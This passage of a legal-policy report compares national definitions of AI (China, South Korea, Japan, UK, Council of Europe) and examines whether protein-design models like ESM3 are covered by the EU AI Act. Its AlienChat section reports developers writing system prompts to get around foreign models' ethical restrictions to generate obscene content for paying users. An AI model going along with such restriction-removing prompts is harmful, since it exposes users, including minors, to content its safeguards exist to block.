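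This definition is unusual because it depends on the relationship between the product and its user. The measures cover a model used as a virtual girlfriend but not the same model used to run a tax helpline. Providers of covered products must not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and must step in when a user appears to be at risk of suicide.

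General-purpose chatbots are difficult to classify. Someone may use a work assistant every night to talk about a divorce, so the conversations are emotional and ongoing even though the provider did not sell it as a companion. The measures do not state how long an interaction must last, or whether the provider's design matters more than the user's habits. The regulators' draft seems to have been broader, since Mayer Brown (2026) listed personalised virtual assistants and interactive chatbots among the services at issue. The exclusions in the final text make it easier for an ordinary assistant to fall outside the measures.

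董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise how the measures define their main concept and propose combining a general description with a list. Article 2 already does something similar, so any improvement would have to come from a better list, perhaps one that deals with general-purpose chatbots by name. Another of their four proposals is more substantial. They want separate duties for direct and indirect providers, because the measures leave it unclear which companies regulators should hold responsible. Those duties would determine who has to prevent harm when one company runs a companion app and another supplies the model.

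### The AlienChat case

A criminal court in Shanghai faced that question before the companion measures existed. Two developers launched AlienChat, a companion app, in May 2023. According to Yicai's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, they connected it to foreign large language models without the required security assessment or registration. They also wrote system prompts, the app's standing instructions to a model, to get around the models' ethical restrictions. Popularity rankings and rewards helped the app's content spread.

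Police detained the two in April 2024. ComplexDiscovery reports that the app had 116,000 registered users by then, 24,000 of whom had paid a total of more than 3.63 million yuan in membership fees, an average of about 150 yuan. In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court convicted both developers of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months.

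The developers had not trained the foreign model that wrote the text. The court took producing obscene material to mean causing the words to appear, not computing them, so the people who wrote the prompts had produced it. The court placed the fault in what the developers had built around the model. There are good reasons for this view, since the developers worked to remove the model's restrictions and collected the fees. The view also does not require a definition of AI, because the offence would be the same if the developers had hired writers.

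The opposing argument is about causation. A prompt makes some replies more likely, but the user's messages and the model's training also shape each reply, so how much the developers contributed is partly a factual question. An expert could investigate it by sending the same users' messages to the model with and without the developers' prompts and comparing the replies. This may be difficult, because the foreign company could have changed or withdrawn the 2023 version.

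The appeal has run into this kind of problem. The Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court heard it in January 2026 and adjourned to await expert opinions on the technology, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). MLex's *China's first AI obscenity case tests criminal liability of companionship chat developers* (2026) reported that the technical disputes concerned foundational issues and that the court was considering whether to appoint experts itself. The court appears not to have issued a judgment by early December.

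The regulatory rules divide responsibility more evenly than the criminal court did. Under the generative AI measures, the app's developers were clearly the provider. Under the deep synthesis provisions, the model's developer could also count as a technical supporter, if Chinese regulators could reach a foreign company. Against foreign services that break the rules, the generative AI measures rely mainly on technical countermeasures, which in practice means blocking them.

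### Local definitions and the missing national law

The general definitions of AI in Chinese law are in local regulations that promote the industry. Shenzhen's regulation, in force since November 2022, defines AI as the use of computers or computer-controlled devices to simulate, extend or expand human intelligence by methods such as perceiving the environment, acquiring knowledge and deduction. Shanghai's regulation, which took effect a month earlier, has a similar definition, but it adds that AI uses knowledge to obtain the best results, and it covers theories and methods as well as working systems.

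These definitions compare machines with people, so they have the vagueness that Schuett criticised. The word "deduction", for example, might cover the hand-written benefits rule. This does limited harm in a promotion law, because qualifying usually brings support from the city. The more likely abuse is AI washing, as with the US defence definition.

Scholars who have drafted a national law have taken a different approach. The first version of the model AI law from a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published in August 2023, defined AI as automated systems that operate with some autonomy, serve certain goals, and can influence physical or virtual environments through predictions, recommendations or decisions. This is close to the OECD's 2019 wording. The definition doesn't require a system to infer, so the program that sends invoice reminders would probably qualify. But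 the draft required permits only for activities on a "negative list", so most systems that met the definition would not have needed one. Scholars at Zhejiang University published their own draft in October 2026.

China does not yet have a comprehensive AI law. IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on one. Wang Ruomeng, a commission official, repeated the promise on 3 November. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) quotes him describing a foundational, comprehensive statute alongside separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. The statute would probably need China's first binding national definition of AI. The separate legislation suggests that the government also means to keep regulating particular services and uses,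 so companies may have to check both the statute and the narrower laws.

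## How do other countries define AI?

South Korea has a general legal definition of AI, which China's promised statute would also need, and South Korean companies have had duties that depend on it since January 2026. Japan also has an AI statute, but it imposes almost no duties. The United Kingdom has no general AI law or general definition, though it has defined AI for narrower purposes such as screening company takeovers. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has an AI treaty whose drafters used the OECD's wording.

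The credit scorecard and the hand-written benefits rule are the most useful systems for comparing these definitions, because the definitions differ most on whether they cover older statistical methods and ordinary code.

### South Korea's two definitions

The South Korean law is called both the AI Basic Act and the AI Framework Act in English. The names differ because of one Korean word in the title, according to a translator's note in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026 with a one-year grace period (Chung, 2026, *Korea Introduces AI Basic Act to Promote Innovation and Trustworthy AI Governance*).

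South Korea's Act defines both "artificial intelligence" and "AI system". Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* translates the definition of artificial intelligence as the "electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities", such as learning, perception and understanding language. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* calls AI systems the main subject of regulation. The Act's definition of an AI system resembles the OECD's and covers an "AI-based system" with varying degrees of autonomy and adaptability that can influence physical or virtual environments through its predictions, recommendations and decisions.

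A system must be "AI-based", so the OECD-style wording matters only if the system first passes the comparison with human abilities. Most ordinary software would meet the other elements, as the invoice program did under the EU's equivalents, so the comparison decides whether that software is covered.

The credit scorecard probably meets the definition. Learning is one of the listed abilities, a computer learned the card's weights from past loans, and the definition has no exception for long-established statistical methods. The scorecard also does much of what used to be a bank manager's job, judging whether a borrower will repay. A bank could still object that multiplying and adding is not an intellectual ability in any meaningful sense. Whether the definition covers scorecards matters to lenders because the Act lists loan screening as a high-impact use, which carries extra duties.

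The hand-written benefits rule is harder to classify, and the English translations show why. Chambers and DLA Piper translate one of the listed abilities as "judgment", while the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) has "decision-making". The benefits rule makes decisions, but it hardly exercises judgment, since officials settled every case in advance. Another ability is "inference" in DLA Piper's version and "reasoning" in the other two, the same ambiguity that Margaret Mitchell complained of in the OECD's "infers". A Korean court will read the Korean text, which has a single word for each ability, but it will still have to decide how much each word covers. If checking an income against a limit counts as judgment, then a ticket machine that checks whether a passenger has paid enough is AI too. A court would probably want to avoid that result, and the easiest way is to exclude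 simple rules.

If the benefits rule did count as AI, it would probably fall in the high-impact category, because the list includes decisions by public bodies about public services. According to CSET's translation, the list also covers the assessment of schoolchildren, and the government can add areas by presidential decree. But adding areas can't help a family whose benefits office uses ordinary code if that code doesn't count as AI.

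The Act handles chatbots through a separate definition of generative AI, as an AI system that produces text, sound, images and other outputs by mimicking the structure and characteristics of "the input data". The last phrase is slightly inaccurate. The legislature must have meant the data used to train the system, since a chatbot's input usually means the user's question, which the chatbot doesn't mimic.

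The Act imposes duties on "AI business operators", who either develop AI or offer products and services that use it. Cooley warns that a "provider" or a "deployer" under EU law could fall into either of these categories. A lender that buys a scorecard from a software company therefore can't work out its role under Korean law from its role under EU law.

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, urges the National Assembly to narrow the Act's broad definition of "AI system" to cover only systems that "create novel governance challenges". That would probably exclude the credit scorecard, because its main danger, unfair refusal, is as old as lending. But challenges stop being novel over time, so somebody would have to decide when a technology had become familiar enough to fall outside the Act, and people might still want protection from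 familiar harms.

ITIF's concern is weaker because the Act's specific requirements apply mostly to generative and high-impact AI. The wording still matters because, according to Chambers, the Act's definitions may spread to other Korean statutes. A broad definition that does little harm in this Act could do more in a law that doesn't limit its requirements in the same way.

### Japan's definition of a technology

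Japan's parliament passed its AI act on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect a week later. According to the legal guide Legal 500, the act does not define artificial intelligence as such. It defines "artificial intelligence-related technology", which has two parts. The first, in the government's English version on Japanese Law Translation, is technology "necessary for realizing the function to substitute intellectual abilities". The Japanese text refers to replacing, by artificial means, the human abilities involved in cognition, inference and judgement. The second is technology for information processing systems that use the first kind to turn an input into an output.

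The credit scorecard fits the definition, since it replaces a loan officer's judgement of risk. The benefits rule seems to fit as well, because a caseworker would otherwise have to decide who qualifies, and the definition doesn't require learning from data. The definition could be read to require that a technology replace cognition, inference and judgement together, which would make the rule a doubtful case, but that reading would also cast doubt on plenty of software commonly called AI.

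A literal reading of the definition may cover computer chips, because modern AI cannot run without them. In a law meant to promote AI, that could be an advantage because the government could support the whole supply chain under a single definition.

Japan's broad definition places very little burden on businesses. Japanese Law Translation's official summary, *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, states the goal of making Japan the "friendliest country to develop and utilize AI", and the main responsibility it gives businesses is to cooperate with government measures. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* notes that the act has no penalties. If a business that uses AI fails to meet its obligations, the government can give it guidance and advice and publish its name. A bank would want to avoid being named, but it has much less to gain than a European bank from arguing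 that a regression isn't AI.

Japan's definition would need another look if the government ever attached real duties to it.

### The United Kingdom's definitions for particular purposes

The United Kingdom had no AI bill in early December 2026 and no timetable for one. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes the G20 countries will agree on them at a summit in November 2027.

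*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for quicker action through a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. In its November reply, the government instead stressed the role of existing regulators.

The committee describes AI by comparison with human cognitive functions, and AI systems as machines that broadly "perceive, learn and act". Used as a legal test, this description would leave out the benefits rule, which never learns. It might also leave out some software that worries the committee, such as programs that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, because an employer could do that with a single hand-written rule about late arrivals.

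UK law does already contain a definition of AI, in the rules on foreign and domestic investment. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, an investor who wants to take over a company in one of 17 sensitive areas of the economy must notify the government and wait for approval. AI is one of those areas. *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), the regulations that set out the areas, define AI as technology enabling "the programming or training of a device or software" to do three things:

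- perceive environments through the use of data;
- interpret data using automated processing designed to approximate cognitive abilities;
- make recommendations, predictions or decisions.

All this must be done to achieve a specific objective. The regulations then list the relevant cognitive abilities, which include learning, reasoning, decision-making and organisation.

The UK regulations cover both "programming or training", whereas EU law separates software that people programmed from software that learned. An old expert system for medical diagnosis would easily qualify under the UK definition. The benefits rule arguably would too, if reading a household's income from a database counts as perceiving an environment. The case for the credit scorecard is stronger than for either, because a computer trained it.

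Somebody buying a bank does not necessarily have to notify the government just because the bank uses a scorecard. The requirement applies only if the target company researches AI, or develops or produces things that use it, for at least one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security. A scorecard estimates whether a borrower will default, which is not obviously identifying anything. Software that spots fraudulent payments as they happen is closer to the first purpose, because a fraud is an event. A company that makes a general-purpose chatbot is also hard to classify, though few people would have thought of that case in 2021.

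The list of purposes therefore limits which deals the rules cover far more than the definition does. Even so, the rules covered too many deals. The government consulted on changes in 2025, and 25 of the 41 responses dealt with AI. Some said the proposed replacement would still cover routine, low-risk business, and some suggested a threshold for computing power, as in California. The UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2026), its response of 12 March, does not include a threshold among the planned changes. The government promised instead to exclude companies that license AI from someone else or use it for routine business, and to concentrate on those that create or modify AI systems themselves. New regulations were to follow later in the year.

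This correction seems sensible because a buyer's lawyers can find out fairly easily whether the target company builds AI or only subscribes to it, without having to decide what counts as a cognitive ability. Some cases remain hard, such as a retailer that adjusts a bought-in model with its own sales data. The government plans to exclude "certain modifications", so the outcome in these cases will depend largely on which ones.

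Britain's newest proposal would regulate AI through a cybersecurity bill. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament on 12 October that the government was considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Within days, the government tabled a clause that would give it power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, explains that if an energy company uses an AI model, both the model and its developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier. On that account, a developer's duties would depend on who its customers are, and a definition of AI would matter much less.

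Smith objects that Britain has no general-purpose model developer and needs quick access to American and Chinese models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Those figures don't show how many of the delays the law's scope caused, but a developer that can't tell whether it is covered has one more reason to launch elsewhere first.

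Without a general definition, members of Parliament also have to ask, one statute at a time, whether the law covers AI. In an amendment list that the UK Parliament published in August, Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the same bill's definition of a relevant digital service. She said she wanted to find out whether the existing words already covered large language models and chatbots.

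### What the common wording harmonises

The Council of Europe opened its convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. Its definition covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate ...", which is almost identical to the OECD's 2023 wording. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal commentary from 2025, lists eleven Council of Europe members among the signatories, along with the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Uruguay and Israel. No state had ratified the treaty when the commentary appeared.

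The Council of Europe's treaty binds governments, and its *Explanatory Report* (2024) notes that it doesn't expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI. No lender would face a fine under it. A scorecard should meet the treaty's definition, since a computer worked out from past loans how to score new applicants. The benefits rule should not, because the report contrasts AI with simpler software that runs on rules written only by people. The EU makes the same distinction, and the European Commission took part in negotiating the treaty.

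Copying the OECD's text has some benefits. Lawyers in different countries can work through the same list of elements, and a company can describe its products once, in terms that many regulators will recognise. Every definition that uses the 2023 wording clearly covers chatbots. A court interpreting "infers" can also look at how foreign courts have interpreted the same word, although there is hardly any case law so far.

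The definitions share wording, but they don't necessarily cover the same ordinary software, because the European Commission reads "infers" more narrowly than the OECD does. They also differ on autonomy, which the EU made part of its definition. The treaty, like the OECD, mentions autonomy in a separate sentence that reads as a description.

Laws that define AI in the same words can still cover different systems if officials make exceptions under one of them. The clearest example is the Commission's paragraph on regression, which has no counterpart in the treaty's definition. Suppose the EU ratifies the convention and a rejected borrower complains that a scorecard discriminated against her. The scorecard might be an AI system under the treaty but ordinary software under the AI Act, even though the two definitions are nearly identical.

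Definitions with different wording can also cover the same system. Japan has signed the convention, but its own statute defines a technology and doesn't require a system to infer. Both definitions cover the scorecard. That may not help a borrower who is refused, since the Japanese act gives the government little more than the power to advise the bank or name it publicly. A shared definition saves a company operating in several countries some work in deciding whether a system is covered, but the company still has to check the guidance, exemptions and duties in each country.

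| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Deciding words | Credit scorecard | Rule-based software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | "electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities" | Probably in, and high-impact | Unsettled; simple rules probably out |
| Japan | AI promotion act of 2025 | "to substitute intellectual abilities" | In | In, read literally |
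| United Kingdom | Investment-screening regulations of 2021 | "programming or training of a device or software" | Meets the definition, but probably not for a listed purpose | Arguably in, but only for a listed purpose |
| Council of Europe | Framework Convention of 2024 | "infers, from the input it receives" | In, on the natural reading | Out if people alone wrote the rules |

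## Are biological design tools covered?

Most definitions would count a working product built on a protein-design model as AI, but its developer usually has few or no duties, because legislators attached duties to decisions about people, services for the public, or very large amounts of computing. Credit scorecards and benefits rules are harder to classify because lawmakers disagree about where AI begins.

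### What the tools do

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. A biological design tool learns patterns from millions or billions of these strings, or from DNA sequences, much as a language model learns from text. It can then predict a protein's shape or propose a protein that nobody has found in nature. In *Artificial Intelligence for Biology*, Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues (2026) analysed 480 biological AI systems for the European Commission's research service, with uses from drug discovery to crop improvement.

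EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein model, in 2024. It comes in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Customers can use ESM3 through an online service, and anyone can download an open version of the smallest model. During training, the developers hid parts of each protein's sequence, structure and function, and the model learned to fill in what was missing. Users likewise supply the parts they know, and the model fills in the rest.

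Biohub's *ESM3*, the developers' own account, describes a test with green fluorescent protein, which makes some jellyfish glow. The developers gave the model a few details from the core of the natural protein and asked for new versions. They made and tested 96 of its proposals. One, unlike any natural protein, glowed about 50 times more faintly than natural versions. Starting from that protein, they generated and tested another 96 and found one about as bright as natural versions, although its sequence was only 58% similar to that of its closest known relative.

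Regulators worry that someone could use the same ability to design something harmful. Hopkins (2025) writes in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* that chatbots might help more people attempt a biological attack, while specialised models could also make the worst possible attack more harmful. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, thinks the specialised tools may be more dangerous than chatbots and probably need their own policy.

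Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, break the path to an attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They call these judgements subjective and ran no experiments to check them. The exact number matters little to their legal analysis, since the EU AI Act would treat ESM3 the same way whether it helped with two steps or six.

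### ESM3 under the AI Act's ordinary rules

EvolutionaryScale's online service is an AI system under the Act, because the model learned from data how to generate its outputs. The open version has no interface, so it is only a model.

The online service does not seem to be high-risk, so the Act's main duties don't apply to it. None of the sensitive uses in Annex III involves designing molecules, and a protein-design service is not normally a regulated product, even if a customer later turns one of its proposals into a drug. Providers of high-risk systems must plan for foreseeable misuse, but the possibility of misuse doesn't make a system high-risk.

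ESM3 might also be exempt from the Act altogether. Article 2(6) (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. That exemption no longer applies to ESM3 because customers have had access to it since 2024.

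Hopkins thinks Article 2(6) does not exempt the largest version of ESM3, because it covers models developed solely for research rather than for commercial use. Recital 25 gives her some support, since it keeps other AI systems within the Act even when researchers use them. But Article 2(6) doesn't mention commerce, and a drug company's search for a new antibody is research and development in the ordinary sense. ESM3's developers call it "a tool for scientists", but they also advertise uses in medicine and clean energy and say they are building versions for drug design.

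The exemption is therefore a more serious obstacle to regulating ESM3 than Hopkins suggests. Qureshi and colleagues don't address it, and a provider could rely on it even if the Commission accepted their reading of every other provision.

University projects may fall outside the Act for a further reason. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, a page of the Act's official text, a developer places a model on the market only by supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A laboratory that posts its model online for other scientists may not be engaged in commercial activity.

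### Is ESM3 a general-purpose AI model?

Most of the debate about biological tools concerns the Act's separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. Article 3(63) defines such a model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems.

ESM3 has the last of these, since a drug company can pass its proposals to other software for ranking or testing. The other two are harder to judge because the Act doesn't explain them. ESM3 can propose sequences, predict shapes, work back from a shape to a sequence, and predict what a protein does. A biologist would call these distinct tasks, but someone thinking of chatbots might see them all as one task, working on proteins.

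In July 2025 the Commission published a test that is easier to apply. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- its training took more than 10^23 FLOP;
- it can generate language (as text or audio), or turn text into images or video.

The compute threshold of 10^23 is based on recital 98 of the Act, which treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. In self-supervised training, the exercises are generated from unlabelled data, as when ESM3 was trained to fill gaps. The Commission estimated how much compute developers typically use to train a model of that size. Its draft set the threshold at 10^22, as a comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows. The Commission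 raised it because the examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not consider representative of what the Act should cover.

The largest and smallest versions of ESM3 appear to fall on opposite sides of the final compute threshold. The largest, with 98 billion parameters, took just over 10^24 FLOP to train, about ten times the threshold. Qureshi and colleagues attribute that figure to the smallest version, but the developers give it for the largest. The Commission notes that training compute is usually proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. If the smallest version was trained on as much data as the largest, it needed about one-seventieth of the compute, or around 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. This rough estimate suggests that the smallest version, which anyone can download, is below the final threshold and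 slightly above the draft one.

This weakens one part of the argument by Qureshi and colleagues. They focus on the open version because it is the easiest for a malicious person to obtain, and they believe that only the language condition excludes it. The compute condition probably excludes it too.

### Whether protein sequences are language

Hopkins proposes two ways to bring models like ESM3 within the guidelines. One is to read "language" as including the language of proteins. She argues that ESM3 reads and writes strings of letters whose order carries meaning, and that the guidelines never say the language has to be human. She could have added that a footnote to the guidelines counts computer code as text, although code is not a human language in the usual sense either.

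The Commission's explanation of the condition makes this reading difficult. It chose language because models that have it can use it "to communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and it thinks no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Hopkins replies that ESM3 does all three within biology. But ESM3 can't explain a contract, and the Commission seems to have valued language because people use it for nearly everything. Code fits that explanation better than proteins do, since people use code to instruct machines in every field.

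Qureshi and colleagues also think the guidelines mean human language, and they write that ESM3 takes no human-language input at any stage. That is a slight overstatement, because users can prompt ESM3 with keywords for a protein's function. But these keywords come from a fixed vocabulary, and users can't converse with the model through them.

Hopkins's other route relies on paragraph 20, under which a model that fails the test is still general-purpose in exceptional cases where it displays significant generality and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the test is "not an absolute rule". Hopkins adds that developers can combine several narrow biological models into something more capable than any of them alone.

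In the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech is not general-purpose if that is all it does well, even though it generates text. A model for "weather patterns or physical systems" is also not general-purpose if it can perform only a narrow set of tasks. Qureshi and colleagues think the weather example closely resembles ESM3. The resemblance is weaker than they suggest, because the example assumes that the model's tasks are narrow, and whether ESM3's tasks are narrow is in dispute.

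Advocates of regulation sometimes describe biological tools in ways that could weaken the case for generality. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a Centre for Long-Term Resilience paper by Smith, Rose and colleagues, defines them as "narrow but highly capable" AI. A company's lawyer could quote that definition to argue that the tools are excluded.

The best legal argument for covering ESM3 may rest on recital 98. Every version of ESM3 has more than a billion parameters and was trained by self-supervision on a very large dataset, and the recital says that such models should be considered general. It doesn't mention language. Recital 99 names text, audio, images and video, but only as typical examples. The guidelines treat those examples as a condition, which the Court of Justice would be free to reject.

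The Court may never rule on this question. Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so its view has more weight here than it does for credit scorecards, where national authorities enforce the Act. If the Commission considers ESM3 outside the definition, no other regulator can impose these duties on the provider.

### Systemic risk

If ESM3 counted as a general-purpose model, that status alone would do little about biological misuse. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source providers can skip the documentation, so the open version of ESM3 might need only the copyright policy and the summary.

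Only providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must evaluate their models for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties apply to open-source models too. Companies can follow a code of practice to comply with the duties, and the code covers biological risks.

A model can enter this group in two ways, one of which is by having "high-impact capabilities." The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, nearly ten times what the largest ESM3 model needed. A provider can contest the presumption but has to supply the evidence. The Commission doesn't accept the argument that safeguards have already made the model safe, because a provider that succeeded with it would no longer have a duty under the Act to maintain those safeguards.

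The Commission can also designate a model below that figure. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the computing used and the kinds of input and output. The annex gives biological sequences as an example of inputs and outputs, and Qureshi and colleagues and Hopkins both take this as a sign that legislators were thinking about biological danger.

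Annex XIII, however, applies only to models that are already general-purpose. The drafters may have meant a chatbot that can also read DNA, in which case the reference has a purpose without covering ESM3. Qureshi and colleagues have the better argument about the Act's aims, since recital 110 mentions biological risks and lower barriers to developing weapons, but those aims can't easily replace the requirement that a model be general-purpose.

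The standard for designation is also difficult to apply to a specialised model. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown. ESM3 can design a protein but can't write a letter, so it is hard to compare with a leading chatbot. The Commission adds that the standard will rise as models improve, so a protein model from 2024 becomes harder to designate each year even though it is no less dangerous.

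Even a successful designation would take time to have an effect. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, but according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Four proposed remedies

Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3. Their quickest remedy is for the Commission to read "generality" broadly, treat ESM3 as a general-purpose model and then designate it as one with systemic risk. This would not require new legislation, but the Commission would have to depart from its own published test, and the provider could challenge the decision in court.

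Hopkins dislikes this approach because it deals with one model at a time. She expects uneven decisions, and she worries that nobody would examine models that never came to the Commission's attention. She would prefer guidance that covers the whole class of biological models.

The Commission could also revise the guidelines on its own, by removing the language condition, adding an exception to it, or accepting generality within a single field such as protein biology. Qureshi and colleagues would combine this with designation.

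A test of generality within a field would need careful drafting. A weather model may forecast rain, wind, floods and crop yields, and a music model may compose, arrange and sing. If performing many tasks in one field is enough, both could count as general-purpose models, without making anyone safer. Protein models worry people more than weather models because of the harm their outputs could do, and no measure of generality accounts for that.

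The third, more direct remedy is to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose. Biological sequences already appear in those criteria, so the amendment would be short. Parliament and the Council would have to agree to it, and they left the definition of a general-purpose model unchanged in the Digital Omnibus of July 2026.

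Qureshi and colleagues also look outside the Act, to the EU's export controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The control list includes some biotechnology but no biological AI models. Adding them might help keep a company's unpublished parameters from reaching certain countries, but it would do nothing about misuse inside the EU, as they acknowledge. It would probably not cover the open version of ESM3 either, because export rules generally exempt freely published software.

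They also suggest putting AI provisions in the Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed in late 2025. That law could require risk assessments for biological tools as such, whether or not they resemble chatbots.

### A separate threshold in the United States

President Biden's 2023 executive order had already tried a rule specific to biology. It set a temporary reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. *Risky Business*, a paper from the nuclear and biological security non-profit NTI, notes that this is a difference of three orders of magnitude. The lower threshold applied regardless of the kind of output a model produced, and developers didn't have to decide whether their model was general.

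Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that xTrimoPGLM-100B, a 100-billion-parameter protein language model, exceeded the biological threshold by a factor of six. The largest ESM3 model exceeds it by a factor of about ten. The open ESM3 model probably falls below it, based on the same estimate that puts it below the EU's figure.

The table compares the two versions of ESM3 with the numerical tests, on the assumption that the smallest model was trained on as much data as the largest.

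| Test | Largest ESM3, about 10^24 FLOP | Open ESM3, perhaps 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| EU recital 98: a billion parameters | Meets it | Meets it |
| EU guidelines: 10^23 FLOP | Meets it | Probably not |
| EU guidelines: language, or images or video from text | Not on the ordinary reading | Not on the ordinary reading |
| EU presumption of high-impact capabilities: 10^25 FLOP | No | No |
| US order of 2023: 10^23 for biological models | Meets it | Probably not |
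| California and New York: 10^26 operations | No | No |

The American rule's lower reporting threshold applied only to models trained mainly on biological data. Suppose a developer had trained a single model with 5 × 10^24 operations, two-fifths of them on proteins and the rest on ordinary text. The model would have had about twice as much biological training as the largest ESM3, but because its data were mostly text, the higher threshold of 10^26 would have applied and the developer would have had nothing to report. In the EU, text in the training data makes a model more likely to be covered, because a model that can write is likely to be general-purpose. Adding text to a protein model could therefore take it out of the American rule and bring it into the European one, while its ability to design proteins stayed much the same.

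The order required companies to report to the government on their training, security and safety tests, but it didn't stop them from releasing a model. The biological threshold was in force for about 15 months before President Trump revoked the order.

The other laws described so far would do little to replace it. The thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are about a hundred times the computing used to train the largest ESM3 model. China's generative AI measures would apply only if a company offered the model to the public and a protein sequence counted as "content". The three frontier AI proposals before the US Congress could cover a protein model only if their definitions of advanced AI were broad enough.

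### Steps in 2026

Public bodies and researchers have spent much of 2026 gathering evidence on biological models. In a report from the Commission's research service, meant to inform both the AI Act and the proposed Biotech Act, Ruiz Serra and colleagues found that frameworks for assessing these models' potential for misuse are still being developed. This may partly explain why the Commission has been slow to designate any of the models, since a designation needs an accepted way to measure the danger.

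In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists (2026), a policy research organisation, produced background papers in January on how experts describe the combined risks of AI and biology and how to reduce them. The United Kingdom still has no general AI bill that could include a rule on biological tools, although Smith and colleagues had already urged the government to act on these tools.

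### Would regulating the tools reduce the risk?

Some researchers doubt that the gap in the law matters much. Qureshi and colleagues cite 2025 work by Aidan Peppin and others that found today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. A design is harmless until someone makes it, which takes materials, equipment and skill. Specialists using ESM3, for example, had to make and test two batches of 96 proteins to get a bright fluorescent one, even though scientists already understood the task well.

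The reply is that a tool can matter even if it helps with only some of the steps in an attack. If an attack needs seven steps to succeed, its overall chance of success is roughly the product of the chances at each step. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool raises the chance at four of the steps from 50% to 60%. The overall chance then rises by a factor of 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about double. Qureshi and colleagues rely on an argument of this kind by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson. But if one of the other three steps nearly always fails, the overall chance is still very small after doubling. Qureshi and colleagues concede that their model compresses the practical barriers, such as getting into a laboratory, into a single step.

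Computing power is also a poor guide to which tools are dangerous. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for a model's abilities. A large protein model might be used only to help chemists find enzymes that break down plastic, one of the uses ESM3's developers advertise. A much smaller model trained on a narrow, sensitive dataset could be more worrying, yet it would fall below every threshold in the table. Lowering the threshold enough to cover the small model would also bring in many harmless ones.

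Many of those models come from universities, whose researchers rarely have compliance staff. The models are also useful. BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted an earlier ESM model to watch for dangerous variants of the COVID virus, and it flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization named them. Hopkins answers that only the most powerful models would face strict duties and that the research exemption would protect academics. That is a fair response to the concern about compliance costs, but the more broadly the exemption applies, the fewer openly released models the law can cover.

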